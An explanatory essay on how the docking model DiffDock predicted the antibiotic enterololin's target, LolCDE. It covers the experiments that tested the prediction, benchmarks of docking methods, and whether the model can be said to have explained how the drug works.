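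The accounts differ on how much the model contributed. According to MIT and Dillon, the prediction pointed the researchers to LolCDE. Gartrell and colleagues write that the group used docking, the general name for this kind of prediction, to test a hypothesis about the Lol system. That hypothesis would have been natural, because in 2023 Stokes's group had discovered abaucin, an antibiotic that attacks the corresponding system in another species. If the researchers already suspected LolCDE, the model deserves less credit for picking it out of hundreds of candidates, but the laboratory tests are equally good evidence either way.

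### What would have refuted the prediction

The group first grew *E. coli* with the drug until resistant mutants appeared, then looked for changes in their DNA. A mutation can protect a bacterium by altering the drug's target so that the drug no longer fits. Such mutations usually lie in the target's gene, often at the binding site, as *Elucidating the Mechanisms of Action of Antimicrobial Agents* explains. The mutants had changes in LolC or LolE, two of the proteins in the complex. If the changes had repeatedly appeared in some other essential protein instead, the prediction would probably have been wrong. Changes in TolC, a channel through which bacteria pump out drugs, would have been weak evidence about the target, because TolC is a common site of resistance mutations whatever the drug's target, as *High-throughput method characterizes hundreds of previously unknown antibiotic resistance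 mutations* reports.

A mutation might also be present by chance and be unrelated to the resistance. To rule this out, researchers can put the mutated gene into bacteria that are still susceptible. *Early Drug Development and Evaluation of Putative Antitubercular Compounds* reports that this made bacteria resistant to the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline. MIT's account doesn't mention this step for enterololin, but several mutants are unlikely to have changes in the same complex by chance.

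Resistance to enterololin appeared in roughly one cell in 10 million to one in 100 million, about as often as with other antibiotics that have a single target. A much lower rate would have suggested that enterololin attacks several proteins, because a bacterium would then need several mutations to become resistant.

The group also used RNA sequencing to measure how the drug changed gene activity. MIT reports that the changes pointed to lipoprotein transport. A typical response to DNA damage, for example, would have counted against the prediction. This test is less specific than the one with mutants, because a response to lipoprotein problems may not reveal which step has failed. Lolamicin, another laboratory's drug that blocks LolCDE, affects cells in much the same way as globomycin, which blocks an earlier step in making lipoproteins.

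Finally, the researchers used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to make the bacteria produce less LolCDE. If enterololin works by blocking LolCDE, less of the drug should be needed to stop these bacteria growing. No change in sensitivity would have counted against the prediction. MIT reports that this experiment also supported it. However, bacteria short of LolCDE build a poorer outer membrane, which might make them more sensitive by letting in more of the drug, whatever its target is. Repeating the experiment in the strain whose membrane is already leaky would be one way to check.

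None of these doubts applies to all three tests. A drug that blocked an earlier step in making lipoproteins might produce the same gene activity, but mutations in LolC and LolE would probably not protect bacteria against it.

The tests are weaker evidence for the exact position that DiffDock predicted, which was in LolE, where lipoproteins bind. *Liganded LolCDE structures reveal a common substrate-LolE interaction guiding bacterial lipoprotein transport* (Szewczyk, Greene and colleagues, 2026) shows that several different lipoproteins touch the same cleft in LolE. That makes the prediction plausible, since a drug in the same place could block them. But some of the resistant mutants had changes in LolC instead, which might alter the site in LolE indirectly or mean that the drug binds somewhere else. An image of LolCDE with enterololin attached would show where the drug binds.

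### The four components

The explanation of why enterololin stops *E. coli* from growing now has all four components:

| Component | Content | Before the tests | After the tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | *E. coli* stops growing | Observed | Observed | Experiment |
| Explanans | Enterololin binds to LolCDE and blocks it | Predicted | Well supported | Model, then experiment |
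| Context | Enough of the drug gets through the outer membrane | Observed | Observed | Experiment |
| Theory | *E. coli* can't survive without moving its lipoproteins | Established | Established | Earlier biology |

The model contributed only part of one row. DiffDock predicts whether and where a molecule binds, but a molecule can bind to a protein without stopping it from working. Before the tests, the prediction was at most part of a how-possibly explanation, like the doctors' guesses about asthma. Barzilay's description of it as a lead that could guide experiments but not replace them seems more accurate than her claim that the study shows AI can provide "mechanistic explanations".

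A separate question is why the drug spares other bacteria. In mice, enterololin had little effect on most other gut microbes, and Stokes's group describes it as specific to the family that includes *E. coli*. Gartrell and colleagues doubt that family determines sensitivity. They suggest that the drug works on bacteria whose LolCDE complex is similar enough to the one in *E. coli*. *Serratia marcescens* belongs to a different family but also has LolCDE, and it is moderately sensitive to the drug. *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which has a different version of the complex, is hardly affected. This explanation fits the proposed mechanism well, but they admit they can't yet explain the differences in potency. Fendiline, the compound from their own laboratories, works on both versions.

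### How much time the prediction saved

The estimates of the time saved come from the researchers themselves, and Stokes's company has licensed the drug. In Dillon's article, Stokes says that a thorough study of how a drug works can take up to two years and cost about $2 million, whereas his group's took six months and cost $60,000. Catacutan estimates the saving at a year and a half. Nobody has repeated the work without the prediction to see how long it would have taken.

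The group still ran its standard tests, so any saving came from having a predicted target to guide them. The prediction may have saved less than the figures suggest. Sequencing the DNA of resistant mutants can identify a target without a prediction, and this is how the group got its first clue about abaucin's target. The group's experience with abaucin probably also made the work on enterololin faster.

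### Docking predictions that failed

Three years earlier, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, had tried to predict the targets of many antibiotics at once. They took 218 compounds that stop *E. coli* from growing and docked each one against 296 essential proteins, a total of 64,528 pairs, using protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2.

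They first looked at 142 pairs for which there was already evidence that the drug acts on the protein. With a strict threshold, the docking program predicted binding for 9.6% of all pairs but only 3 of the 142 (2.1%). With a looser threshold, it predicted binding for 31% of all pairs and 43 of the 142 (30%). Picking pairs at random would have worked at least as well.

They then tested all 218 compounds on 12 of the proteins in the laboratory. They scored the predictions by the probability that the program ranks a compound that inhibits the protein above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the program averaged 0.48. The AlphaFold2 structures apparently didn't cause the poor result, because structures determined by experiment gave 0.46 for the proteins that had them.

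Wong and colleagues used an older program, AutoDock Vina, and newer methods have done better on the same data. Rescoring the results with machine learning raised the average to as much as 0.63, and *DynamicBind*, a model from 2024, reached 0.68. That is still far too low to identify a drug's target. A program with a 68% chance of ranking the true target above any given other protein would place, on average, about 96 wrong proteins ahead of it in a set of 300.

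DiffDock has had mixed results on a different task, predicting a molecule's position in a protein. *Deep-Learning Based Docking Methods* (2024) compared it with conventional programs in cases where the binding site was known. DiffDock's top-ranked prediction was close to the true position 45% of the time, compared with 68% for a program called Surflex-Dock. The code released with the enterololin study is for a later version, DiffDock-L, so the 45% figure may not apply to it. But one correct prediction about LolCDE isn't enough to establish how often the model is right. Researchers would have to run it on many antibiotics with known targets and count the failures as well as the successes.

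### Who explained it?

Stokes stresses that DiffDock gave him only a prediction. On one view, the model supplied a hypothesis and the scientists explained how the antibiotic works. They knew why a bacterium needs its lipoproteins, designed experiments that could have produced evidence against LolCDE as the target, and interpreted the results. A docking program does none of this, and it will predict a binding position even for a molecule that doesn't harm bacteria.

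The opposing view is that the scientists didn't supply every part of the explanation either. They relied on other laboratories' research on lipoproteins and used machines to sequence the mutants' DNA. Andrew Edwards, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, says of antibiotic projects that use AI, "No one person understands every aspect of the project." If explaining something meant supplying or even understanding every part of the explanation, perhaps nobody would have explained how enterololin works.

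This is a good argument that an explanation can rest on a borrowed idea. Where the idea came from (a neural network, a textbook or a guess) doesn't affect whether enterololin blocks LolCDE. But the argument doesn't show that DiffDock explained anything. The DNA sequencer also supplied something essential, and nobody would say it explained why the bacteria died.

Someone had to recognise that binding to LolCDE would answer the question and judge how far to trust each part of the answer. A microbiologist can do this without understanding diffusion models, provided she knows that docking predictions are often wrong and how to test them. People did this work in the study, but the argument does not require that. A program would have a much better claim than DiffDock to have explained how the drug works if it connected the prediction with the biology, chose the experiments, and would abandon LolCDE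 if the mutants implicated a different target.
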